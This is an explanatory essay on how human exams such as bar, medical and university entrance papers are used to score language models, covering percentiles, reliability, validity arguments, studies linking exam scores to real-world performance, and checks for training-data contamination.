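# Using human exams to measure language models: validity, changing cohorts and comparable scores

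## How exams turn answers into scores, and how models came to sit them

Exams written for people have become a standard way to measure large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer, researcher or journalist gives a model a university entrance paper or a licensing exam, marks the answers, and reports the result as a pass, a grade, or a percentile among the people who sat the same exam. Such results feel familiar because most people have taken exams, but exam boards designed the scores for human candidates, and it takes several steps to get from an answer sheet to a phrase like "top 10%". This section first explains those steps for a human candidate, because the problems with scoring models begin there.

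### From answers to a percentile

An imaginary candidate, Mina, answers 62 of the 80 questions on a mathematics paper correctly. Her raw score, the marks she earned before any adjustment, is 62. Tan and Michel (2011), in *Why Do Standardized Testing Programs Report Scaled Scores?*, distinguish this from the percent-correct score, which for Mina is 77.5%. Neither score is much use alone, because 62 on a hard paper may be a better performance than 70 on an easy one. For this reason, raw scores on different versions of a test are not comparable, according to the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE graduate admissions test.

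Exam boards therefore usually convert the raw score to a scaled score, on a scale of their own choosing. A common choice, which Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, give as typical, has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The standard deviation measures spread: roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average. Suppose that Mina's cohort, the people who sat the exam at the same administration, averaged 50 marks with a standard deviation of 12. Mina is 12 marks above the average, which is one standard deviation, so:

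scaled score = 500 + 100 × (62 − 50) / 12 = 600

The calculation above is enough for one paper and one cohort. Exam boards that want a 600 to mean the same thing every year must also adjust for the difficulty of each new paper, which is called equating.

The last step converts the score to a percentile, the percentage of a named group of candidates who scored below it. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean (Harvill, 1991, *An NCME Instructional Module on Standard Error of Measurement*), which on Mina's scale is between 400 and 600. The other 32% split evenly between the two tails, so 16% are above 600 and 84% are below it, which puts Mina at about the 84th percentile. On the same curve, a 500 is at the 50th percentile and a 700 is at about the 98th.

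Percentiles are easy to understand but also easy to misuse. Equal differences in percentile don't correspond to equal differences in score. Moving from the 45th percentile to the 55th takes about 25 points on Mina's scale, while moving from the 90th to the 95th takes about 36, because fewer candidates have scores in that range. Percentiles also depend on how ties are counted. The usual method, according to ETS, is to count everyone below the candidate plus half of those with the same score, but some boards count none of the ties and others count all of them. On an exam with only five possible grades, this choice can change a candidate's percentile considerably.

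A percentile compares a score with those of a particular group. Reaching the 84th percentile of people applying to study mathematics is a very different achievement from reaching the 84th percentile of all 18-year-olds.

### Grading by rank and grading to a standard

An exam board can turn scores into grades in two ways. In norm referencing, it grades by rank, for example by giving an A to the top 20% of the cohort whatever their marks. In criterion referencing, it sets a standard in advance, such as 60 marks out of 80, and passes everyone who reaches it. The mark that separates a pass from a fail is called the cut score.

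The two rules can give different results when the candidates change. Mina, at the 84th percentile, gets an A under the rank rule and a pass under the fixed standard. Suppose she had scored the same 62 on an equally hard paper a year later, in a stronger cohort that averaged 56 marks, again with a standard deviation of 12. She would be only half a standard deviation above the mean, around the 69th percentile, so she would lose the A but still pass the fixed standard. Under a fixed standard, the proportion of people who pass can rise or fall with the quality of the cohort.

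Countries argue about whether to grade by rank or against a fixed standard. Jung (2026) reported in November, in *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny*, that South Korea's National Education Commission has proposed considering "absolute grading", a fixed standard, for the national university entrance exam. Rank grading suits an exam that hands out a limited number of university places. Fixed standards suit licensing, where the public mostly wants to know that a new doctor or lawyer knows enough, not how they rank against others.

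A language model's rank-based grade depends partly on the people who took the exam that year, so interpreting it requires knowing how they performed. A pass or fail against a fixed standard doesn't depend on how others performed, but it shows only whether the model met that standard, which was set with people in mind.

### How much of a score is luck

If Mina sat another version of the same exam next week, she would probably not get exactly 600 again. She might guess better or worse, or get more questions on topics she had revised. Reliability is how consistent scores are across such repetitions. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) lists the kinds of repetition that matter: different occasions, different editions of the test, and different people marking the answers.

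The classical theory behind this, which Harvill sets out, splits each observed score into a true score and an error. The true score is what a candidate would average over many interchangeable versions of the exam. The error is whatever chance added or took away on the day. Across a group of candidates, and so long as the errors really are random:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

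Variance is the standard deviation squared. A reliability of 1 would mean that none of the variance in scores comes from random error, and a reliability of 0 would mean that all of it does. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in a standard handbook, uses the word more loosely, reserving "reliability" for the general idea of consistency and treating this kind of coefficient as one of several measures of it.

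A coefficient describes a whole group, so it gives Mina no idea how far to trust her own score. For that she needs the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error, in the same units as the score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If the reliability of Mina's exam is 0.91, the standard error is 100 × √0.09, or 30 points. One standard error either side of 600 gives a band from 570 to 630. That band runs from about the 76th percentile to the 90th, which is rather wide for an exam with respectable reliability.

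Harvill cautions that the standard error describes how observed scores scatter around a known true score, and nobody knows Mina's true score. Using it to build a band for her true score from her observed 600 is only an approximation, which most users of score bands ignore. People with high scores have, on average, had a little luck, so a better estimate of her true score is closer to the mean. Multiplying her distance from the mean by the reliability gives 500 + 0.91 × 100, or 591. The standard error also varies along the scale, and in raw marks it tends to be largest in the middle of the range, often more than twice its smallest value.

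None of these figures automatically applies to a language model. Harvill stresses that a test's reliability varies with the group of people who took it and the method used to estimate it. An exam board calculates its standard error from thousands of human answer sheets, which reflect tiredness and guessing. A model's answers can also vary between attempts, but for different reasons, and measuring that variation requires running the model more than once.

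### Validity

Reliability concerns only random error. If a board printed a wrong answer key and every marker applied it perfectly, the scores would still be consistent. Skill at exam technique isn't random error either. Classical theory counts it as part of the true score, which is why Harvill quotes the statistician Julian Stanley's remark that a true score is not "the ultimate fact in the book of the recording angel".

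Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so the common phrase "a valid test" is incomplete without naming the interpretation. Mina's 600 might mean that she has learned the school syllabus, and it might also mean that she will cope with a university engineering course. To support the first interpretation, someone could compare the questions with what schools teach. To support the second, someone would have to follow students into their degrees and see whether those with higher scores did better. The evidence could be excellent for one interpretation and poor for the other, even though the exam and the score are the same.

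Both readings refer to a construct, the ability or body of knowledge that the exam is meant to measure. Exam boards have spent decades gathering evidence that their papers measure particular constructs in particular kinds of people. When the candidate is a language model, the interpretation needs new evidence, even if the paper and marking scheme are unchanged.

### How models came to sit exams

Researchers first gave models exam questions in bulk, with little interest in any single exam. Such questions come with answer keys and cover a wide range of subjects, and a computer can mark the multiple-choice ones in seconds. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, released in 2018, collected grade-school science questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) followed in 2020 with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law and medicine. Collections like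 these, with a fixed scoring rule, are called benchmarks. For several years, MMLU scores were among the figures developers quoted most when they announced a new model.

A benchmark built from exam questions differs from an exam in that its score is just the percentage of correct answers, with no scaling and no cohort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the builders often took questions from poorly documented sources, and that the "human performance" they reported alongside model scores came from whoever was available. For MMLU, that meant crowd workers, people paid small sums online to do short tasks. Readers could see that one model had scored higher than another, but had very little idea which humans either model had outperformed.

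Whole exams supplied the missing comparison. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it made headlines by taking, and often passing, law school tests, the US medical licensing exam and business school finals, as Capelouto (2023), in *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, recalled a few months later. By then OpenAI had made exams part of the launch of its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published in March of that year, listed 34 results on exams and contests, most of them with percentiles, alongside those of the older GPT-3.5. A few of them show how many kinds of score the list contained:

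| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (licensing of US lawyers) | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 163, about 88th percentile | 149, about 40th percentile |
| AP Biology (advanced school course) | grade 5, 85th to 100th percentile | grade 4, 62nd to 85th percentile |
| AP English Literature | grade 2, 8th to 22nd percentile | grade 2, 8th to 22nd percentile |
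| Introductory Sommelier, theory | 92% correct | 80% correct |

The wide ranges in the AP rows come from ties and are not margins of error. An AP exam has only five grades, and 15% of the people who took AP Biology got the top one, so a 5 could fall anywhere from the 85th percentile upwards. The list gives no percentile for the sommelier theory exam.

To produce these figures, OpenAI had to do the work of an exam board. Its staff used official past papers where they could and bought practice papers where they couldn't. They paid qualified contractors to mark the formal essays and converted raw marks into final scores using the best public approximations they could find. For the GRE, they multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130, and for AP exams they used a score calculator on a study website. They then looked up each result in the most recent score distribution available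 for that exam. The method was reasonable, but every step was open to argument. The bar exam figure, which OpenAI put in the report's abstract as "around the top 10% of test takers", became the most famous result and later the most disputed.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and leading models of late 2026 get full marks on some sections of national exams. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, describes a newspaper's trial in which Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered every English reading and mathematics question on South Korea's entrance exam. ChatGPT earned perfect scores in nine of 15 subjects in Japan's unified entrance exams, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*.

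### Four claims people draw from a result

Reports like these usually involve four different claims, and writers often establish one and then write as if they had established the others.

1. The model would pass. This is a claim about a cut score. JST's *GPT achieves 92.9% accuracy on the National Veterinary Licensing Examination* (2026) makes it about a Japanese licensing exam. Checking it takes a fair paper, honest marking and the right pass mark, and no information about how other candidates did.

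2. The model outranks a given share of candidates. OpenAI's "top 10%" is a claim of this kind, and so is the headline of Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026), which adds that the model got more points than any human. Here the cohort matters as much as the model does. Beating the people who sat one exam in one spring is different from beating people in general.

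3. The model has the ability the exam tests. A good mark in mathematics becomes "it can reason mathematically". People argue in the other direction as well: Capelouto quotes the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who took GPT-4's results to show that it was "incapable of abstract creativity". Either way, the speaker assumes that the questions draw on the same ability in a model as they do in a person.

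4. The model can do the work the exam guards. Passing the bar exam is one of the conditions for practising law, so a model that passes can look like a model ready to practise. No row in OpenAI's list tests that, and the same abstract that announced the bar exam result described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

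## Deciding what the score is supposed to show

Anyone reporting an exam result should decide what to claim before choosing an exam paper, because "the model would pass" and "the model can do the work" need very different evidence. Exam researchers use a method called argument-based validity, in which they write down every step between the answer sheet and the conclusion, then look for evidence on each step.

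### How validity became an argument

The method comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Testers at the time relied mainly on the two checks described for Mina's 600, which compare the questions with a syllabus and the scores with later performance. Neither works well for a quality like anxiety, which has no syllabus and no outside measure that everyone accepts. For such qualities, Cronbach and Meehl described construct validation, which means collecting many kinds of evidence and checking whether one explanation fits them all.

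In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) This result shows only that the test predicts sweating. To say that it measures proneness to anxiety, a researcher needs other results, such as a correlation of 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The researcher also needs to rule out other explanations. If the scores have almost no relationship with social class or career aims, the test probably isn't measuring academic ambition.

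Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, argued in 1989 that all these kinds of evidence bear on the single question of what the scores mean. He also stressed two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as a bar exam would if it had no questions on criminal law, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, as they would if slow typists ran out of time on the essays.

Messick's theory was hard to apply, and Michael Kane turned it into something closer to a procedure. Kane was research director at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces much of the US bar exam. In *Reflections on Bar Examining*, Kane (2009) describes an interpretation of a score as a series of inferences, and says the interpretation is questionable if any one of them is. He advises claiming no more than the use of the score requires, since modest claims need less evidence.

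*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning in four steps: state the inference, list the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence for and against each condition, and cut the inference back to what the evidence supports. People skip the last step. The paper's main example is ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but the models that had done better on the original test still did better on the new one. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a fairly good guide to which of two models is better, but a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong on other pictures.

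### The chain for a human candidate

Omar, a hypothetical law graduate, correctly answers 150 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on a bar exam and passes. Five links connect his answers to his licence. They combine the general scheme in *Validation of educational assessments* with Kane's scheme for bar exams in an earlier article, *The Role of Licensure Tests*.

The first link is marking, which turns Omar's answers into a score of 75%. It holds if the answer key is right and the markers follow it.

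The second is generalisation, from these 200 questions to all the similar questions that the board could have asked. If the 200 were a random sample, the standard error of Omar's percentage would be:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.03

One standard error either side of Omar's score gives a range of 72% to 78%. This range is approximate because real exam boards choose questions topic by topic, but we can clearly infer something from 200 questions about how Omar would have done on others he might have faced.

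The next link is competence, the claim that Omar answers such questions well because he knows the law and can apply it. Boards support this link mainly through the exam's content. Panels of experts decide what a new lawyer must know, and question writers try to cover as much of it as they can.

The fourth link, from competence to readiness for practice, is weaker than most people suppose. Kane says that competence is necessary for good practice but not sufficient. Lawyers who don't know contract law are a danger to clients, but knowing it well doesn't prevent them from being careless or dishonest. He also says that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better lawyer, and that the exam isn't meant to predict how anyone's career will go.

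The last link is use, the decision to give Omar a licence, which rests on more than the exam. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026) lists education and experience alongside examinations as the usual requirements for a professional credential, and bar authorities also check a candidate's character. Omar's law school teachers have watched him work for years, on projects far longer than any exam.

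Watching candidates do the job would skip the chain, but the results can be unreliable. Kane describes how the US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to build a reliable test of medical students at the bedside. When two observers rated the same student in two different situations, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. People's performance varies a lot from one case to the next, so a reliable score needs many cases, and an exam can cover 200 in a day.

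### The same chain for a model

Suppose a language model answers the same 150 questions correctly. Its score is also 75%, and the formula gives the same standard error. Most of the later links depend on facts about Omar that nobody needed to write down, because they are true of almost everyone who takes a bar exam.

| Link | Fact about people behind it | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Almost none, on multiple-choice questions | Carries over |
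| Generalisation | Limited memory: nobody remembers thousands of past questions word for word | Carries over only if the paper is new to the model |
| Competence | Limited memory: learning the rules is easier than memorising the answers | Needs new evidence |
| Readiness | Skills that usually come together in a trained adult | Needs a separate test of each skill |
| Use | Years of supervised training, a record of conduct, and a person whom clients can hold responsible | Needs other safeguards |

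A model can read more practice questions in training than any student could in a lifetime, which makes its score harder to interpret in two ways. First, it may have already seen the questions on the paper, a problem known as contamination. Exam boards take the human equivalent seriously. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, a blog post from an assessment company, points out that a candidate who saw the paper the night before faces disqualification whatever the mark, because the mark no longer supports the usual conclusions. Second, even when the paper is new, the model may have seen hundreds of questions similar to each one on it. Omar, with his limited memory, would have struggled to reach 75% without understanding some law, but whether a model could do so has to be tested by experiment.

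The readiness link relies on skills that the exam never tests. Omar can read a client's email, notice that a page is missing from a contract, remember what he promised last week, and ask a colleague for help when a task is beyond his ability. A board doesn't examine these skills, partly because someone who has finished law school nearly always has them. People develop the tested and untested skills together, through the same years of schooling and work. A model acquires its skills differently, so a high exam score is much weaker evidence that it has the untested ones.

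The mismatch between an exam and the job can make a score understate a model's usefulness as well as overstate it. A bar exam forbids reference books and rewards recall, while a lawyer at work can look things up. A model connected to a legal database might be more useful in an office than its closed-book score suggests.

### The case against human exams

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that testing language models with human exams rests on an ontological error, a mistake about the kind of thing being measured. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

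The argument has two parts. First, test makers choose and weight their questions using the answers of a particular group of people, such as English-speaking adults. Models don't belong to that group, so the questions may relate to one another differently in models. Second, the trait being measured, whether extraversion or legal reasoning, is a summary of regularities in human behaviour, which models may not share. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct, the trait a test is meant to measure, as "some postulated attribute of people". Sühr and colleagues leave open whether models can have such traits, but say that researchers must first test whether the questions measure the same thing in people and models, a condition called measurement invariance.

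Their main example is a personality test on which people answer from 1 to 5. In one human sample, the average scores on the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, all near the middle of the scale. The test reverses the scoring of some questions, so a model that gives the same answer to everything also ends up near the middle. A researcher could then report a "human-like personality" in a model that had ignored the questions. This warning is convincing for personality tests but less so for exams, because always answering C would not earn 75% on a bar exam. A high exam score rules out many trivial explanations, but not more interesting ones, such as the model half-remembering practice questions.

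Sühr and colleagues also distrust the common defence that models that score high on one test score high on others. If all the tests share the same flaw, their agreement doesn't show that they are valid. The common factor might be model size and the amount of training text, and calling that "intelligence" would add nothing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more practical objection in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil soon after GPT-4's release. They argued that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills, which are hard to test on paper. An exam score therefore overstates a model's ability compared with a person's.

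Suppose a job is half knowledge and half dealing with clients. A human professional scores 70 on each, and a model scores 95 on knowledge and 50 on dealing with clients. The model leads by 25 points on an exam that tests only knowledge, but by only 2.5 points on the whole job, where it averages 72.5 and the human averages 70.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that GPT-4 could answer many exam questions with shallower reasoning than a person would need. That was a judgement about one model, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but their point about the content of exams applies to any model. The exam doesn't test how well someone handles clients, so it can't measure that skill even in a model with perfect recall and excellent reasoning.

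### Two replies

One reply to critics of human exams is that the usual alternative, a benchmark built by AI researchers, has had much less scrutiny. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition, and the builders of nearly half reported no evidence or reasoning that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds that the problem has become more pressing as developers move from narrow tasks to broad abilities such as "reasoning", which are harder to define.

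An exam board decides how much each subject should count, but nobody chose MMLU's weights to reflect a theory of general knowledge. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, as Sühr and colleagues note, so a simple average over all questions gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry. An exam also comes with the scores of thousands of people who had a reason to try hard, unlike the crowd workers behind MMLU's human scores. Nguyen and colleagues' preference for well-validated human tests is therefore easy to understand when the goal is to compare models with people.

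But only part of that validation transfers to models. The exam's coverage of the subject and the human scores are still as good as they were. The evidence that a high score indicates a certain ability came from people, so someone has to collect it again for models. Sühr and colleagues would prefer to build new tests for AI, but they admit that several basic questions are unsettled. For example, a test maker needs to define a population, and it isn't obvious how to do that for language models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Until someone solves this, we have to choose between imperfect human exams and benchmarks that are mostly worse.

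The other reply is to drop the claim about traits. "The model answered 75% of the questions on this paper correctly" describes task performance, and it is true whether or not the model has anything like legal reasoning. Extending it to other questions of the same kind requires no assumptions about minds, only what Freiesleben and Zezulka call the generalisation conditions. The questions must be independent of the model, drawn independently from one population of questions, and numerous enough. Sühr and colleagues also accept a version of this reading, since they agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking models trained on the same data.

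This reply succeeds, and it fits Kane's advice to keep claims modest. It is enough to support the claim that a model would pass, and also the claim that a model outranks some share of the candidates, as long as that ranking is only about the exam. Sühr and colleagues warn that a comparison between a model and a group of people on one task may not hold on another. A model that beats most candidates on the bar exam could beat far fewer of them at drafting a will.

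Taken literally, an exam score shows only how well a model answers exam questions, which few people need to know. No client needs someone to answer bar exam questions, for example. Employers, patients and regulators care about the score because they take it as a sign of how well the model would perform outside the exam. That is justified only to the extent that exam scores predict such performance.

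### Do exam scores predict performance at work?

Even for people, the evidence linking exam scores to performance at work is thin. In Nevada, researchers compared recently admitted lawyers' bar exam results with ratings of their effectiveness by supervisors, peers and judges. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reports that scores on the multiple-choice part had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The written parts did no better overall, though they correlated modestly with judges' ratings.

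One reason to expect a weak relationship is that people who fail the bar exam don't become lawyers, so the researchers could study only those who passed. Cutting off the low scores shrinks a correlation. If scores and effectiveness had a true correlation of 0.50 among all candidates, and the scores of those who passed were only 60% as spread out, the correlation among them would be about:

0.50 × 0.6 / √(1 − 0.50² + 0.50² × 0.6²) ≈ 0.33

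That is a large drop, but 0.33 is still well above negligible. Kane also urges caution because lawyers do such varied work that any single rating of effectiveness is crude, and because the easily available measures, such as income and disciplinary records, depend on much besides legal skill. He therefore defends the bar exam as a check on essential knowledge, not as a forecast of effectiveness. A headline writer who treats a model's pass as a forecast is claiming more for the exam than its makers claim when people take it.

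Researchers can run comparisons with models that would be impossible with human candidates, because a model that fails an exam can still attempt the work, and can attempt thousands of cases in an afternoon. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison for MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years, 60% used benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA.

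For each MedQA question, whose correct answer was either a drug or a diagnosis, the researchers found 10 doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which that answer appeared in the plan for the patient. A model that knew the relevant medicine should have been able to use it on both the exam question and the patient cases. The researchers then calculated how often each model was right about the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly. If the exam predicted practice perfectly, this figure would be 100%.

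| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Patient cases matched to correct MedQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the patient cases than on the exam. When a model had answered an exam question correctly, its expected accuracy on the matching cases was 1 to 14 percentage points higher. Alaa and colleagues call this little improvement, which is fair for GPT-4 but somewhat understates the gain for Orpomed, whose accuracy rose from 24% to 38%. More strikingly, Llama 3 ranked second from the bottom on MedQA but first on the patient cases. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.06, so the exam score was no help in choosing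 between them.

Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its accuracy for reasons that may have had little to do with medical knowledge. Without GPT-4, the correlation is about 0.18. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that two cases with the same diagnosis may differ in other ways. They present the experiment as a demonstration of the method, and it is more useful for that than for judging medical exams. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026.

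The comparison suggests why the scores differed. MedQA lists possible answers, unlike a patient's chart, and every model's accuracy fell when the researchers added more options. MedQA also has a larger share of questions on diagnosis, and a smaller share on treatment, than real notes would call for. Its question writers include the details that matter and leave out most others, while real notes mention far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision.

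A later experiment also tested how well people do when they use a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home, such as a sudden severe headache. Three doctors had written ten of these scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

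Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing an action.

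Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam scores would have predicted how well people did with the models' help. They tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well their users did. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a second model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult.

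In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms, and fewer than half of those users supplied more later. Doctors learn to ask about what a patient hasn't mentioned. The models suggested a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models' advice also varied. When two people described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

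The models had the medical knowledge that the exam tests, as their results on the full scenarios confirm. The failure came in putting that knowledge to use, which depends most on skills that people usually have together. A medical student who passes the licensing exam has also spent years talking to patients, but a model's exam score doesn't show whether it can draw out a missing symptom. The participants were acting out written scenarios, and real patients might try harder or panic. The experiment took place in late 2024, so its percentages shouldn't stand for current models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too, which only a new trial with real users could settle.

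The four claims that people commonly draw from an exam result therefore call for quite different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model would pass | A full paper that is new to the model, marking by the official rules, the official pass mark, and repeated runs if the score is close to it | A good score on practice questions or on one section |
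| The model outranks a given share of candidates | Everything needed for a pass except the pass mark, plus the scores of a named group of people on the same or an equivalent paper | A percentile with no named group |
| The model has the ability the exam tests | Scores that hold up on new questions and formats, agreement with other sound tests of the same ability, and a check that the questions measure the same thing in models and people | A high score, or agreement with benchmarks that nobody has validated |
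| The model can do the work the exam guards | Results on real or realistic tasks, with the people who would use the model, compared with how they manage without it | Any exam score, even a perfect one |

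## Choosing a paper the model has not seen

Supporting even the simplest claim, that a model would pass an exam, requires a complete paper the model has not seen. Such papers are hard to find because most publicly available ones have been online for years, often with their answers, and companies train language models on text from all over the web.

### Where papers come from

| Source | Exposure | Closeness to the real exam | Human scores |
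|---|---|---|---|
| Official past papers | High, and rising every year | Exact | The best available |
| Commercial practice tests | Varies | An imitation of unknown difficulty | Usually none for that test |
| Secure questions that a board has never published | Low until someone uses them | Exact | Good, but the board holds them |
| Papers sat after the model's training ended | None for the exact questions | Exact, if the official text is available | Often late |

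Official past papers are useful because real candidates sat them and the board has often published the scores. However, the papers with the best human statistics are usually the oldest and the ones a model is most likely to have seen. It takes time for boards to release their statistics and for researchers to work out how hard each question was. Meanwhile, teachers post worked solutions and students argue about the difficult questions on forums.

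Practice tests from a publisher may be less widely copied, but no cohort has sat them under exam conditions. OpenAI used some to test GPT-4 and took the percentiles from people who had sat the real exams, which works only if the two are equally hard. Suppose Mina had earned her 62 marks on a practice paper that was 3 marks easier than the real exam. She would have earned about 59 on the real exam, which is the 77th percentile, but the published table would place her at the 84th.

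Exam boards keep some questions secret to reuse them. These would be good for testing a model, but outsiders need the board's permission to use them, and nobody else can check the result without seeing the questions. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about AI researchers' private benchmarks, and add that the builders can give some organisations access and refuse others. Sending secret questions to a company's servers also risks leaking them.

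For most people, the best option is a paper that candidates sat after the model's training ended. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), using South Korea's university entrance exam, which 554,174 people took in November 2025. The people who write and review the exam spend about 40 days beforehand without phones or outside contact. Within two hours of the exam's release, the researchers had typed up all 46 mathematics questions and started running them on 24 models. Some versions of GPT-5 scored 100 out of 100.

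Those models could not have trained on the exact questions. Pyeon and colleagues also say that no model could have trained on similar ones, which is too strong. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for problems like the 30 in the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and found similar versions of eight. Most of the eight were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that the overlap didn't affect their overall results.

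New papers have other drawbacks. The human scores may not be out yet. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on two American mathematics contests from 2022 before the organisers had published that year's scores, so it used the 2021 score distributions and warned of wide uncertainty. An official text may not be available either, as with the reconstructed papers from China's gaokao in 2026. The model also has to run without web search, since solutions can appear online within hours. Developers may then train their next model on the paper, so it may not stay unseen.

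A few organisers have let models enter alongside people. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report from the MathArena project, describes two such entries in university-level contests. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer contest marked one set of AI solutions without knowing where it came from, while the Putnam jury marked six sets and knew that models had written them. One system scored 86% on the Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. Entering a contest this way provides a new paper, official marking and a human cohort, but it depends on the organisers being willing.

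### Searching the training data

People who have to use an older paper can check whether its questions were in the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by looking for matching text. It removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training documents, then picked three 50-character strings at random from each question. If any of the three appeared in a training document, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated.

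Sampling makes the search cheaper but less thorough. Suppose a web page had copied half of a long question, so that half of its possible 50-character strings would match. The chance of all three samples missing is about:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

OpenAI then scored each exam again without the matched questions and said it reported the lower of the two scores. The share of matched questions was zero for the bar exam, 39% for the LSAT and 100% for the GRE essays, so no essay questions were left to score. On the LSAT's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 got 64% of the matched ones right and 84% of the others. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, but the matched questions may have been harder. Across all the exams, GPT-4 did better on the matched questions about as often as it did worse, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect.

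That conclusion depends on the search, which could miss questions the model had seen. Without spaces, 50 characters is roughly ten English words, so changing one word in every eight or so would usually prevent any match. The search would also miss a translation, or a worked solution that didn't repeat the question. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in wording could cause misses, and that some of its matches could be false alarms. It also didn't check the much smaller set of data used in the last stage of training.

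Paraphrases of test questions matter because models learn from them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on three popular benchmarks, including MMLU. Text matching can miss paraphrases, and it can also wrongly flag two different multiple-choice questions because they share a set of options.

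Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much text matching misses. They looked in the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are examples that would teach a model to solve a test question despite being worded differently. They found at least one for 76% of the questions in one programming benchmark and for every question in another. GPT-4's 50-character search would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates found for the first benchmark and 0.3% for the second. Adding the other methods they tested, four for the first benchmark and six for the second, raised these figures to 10.9% and 0.6%.

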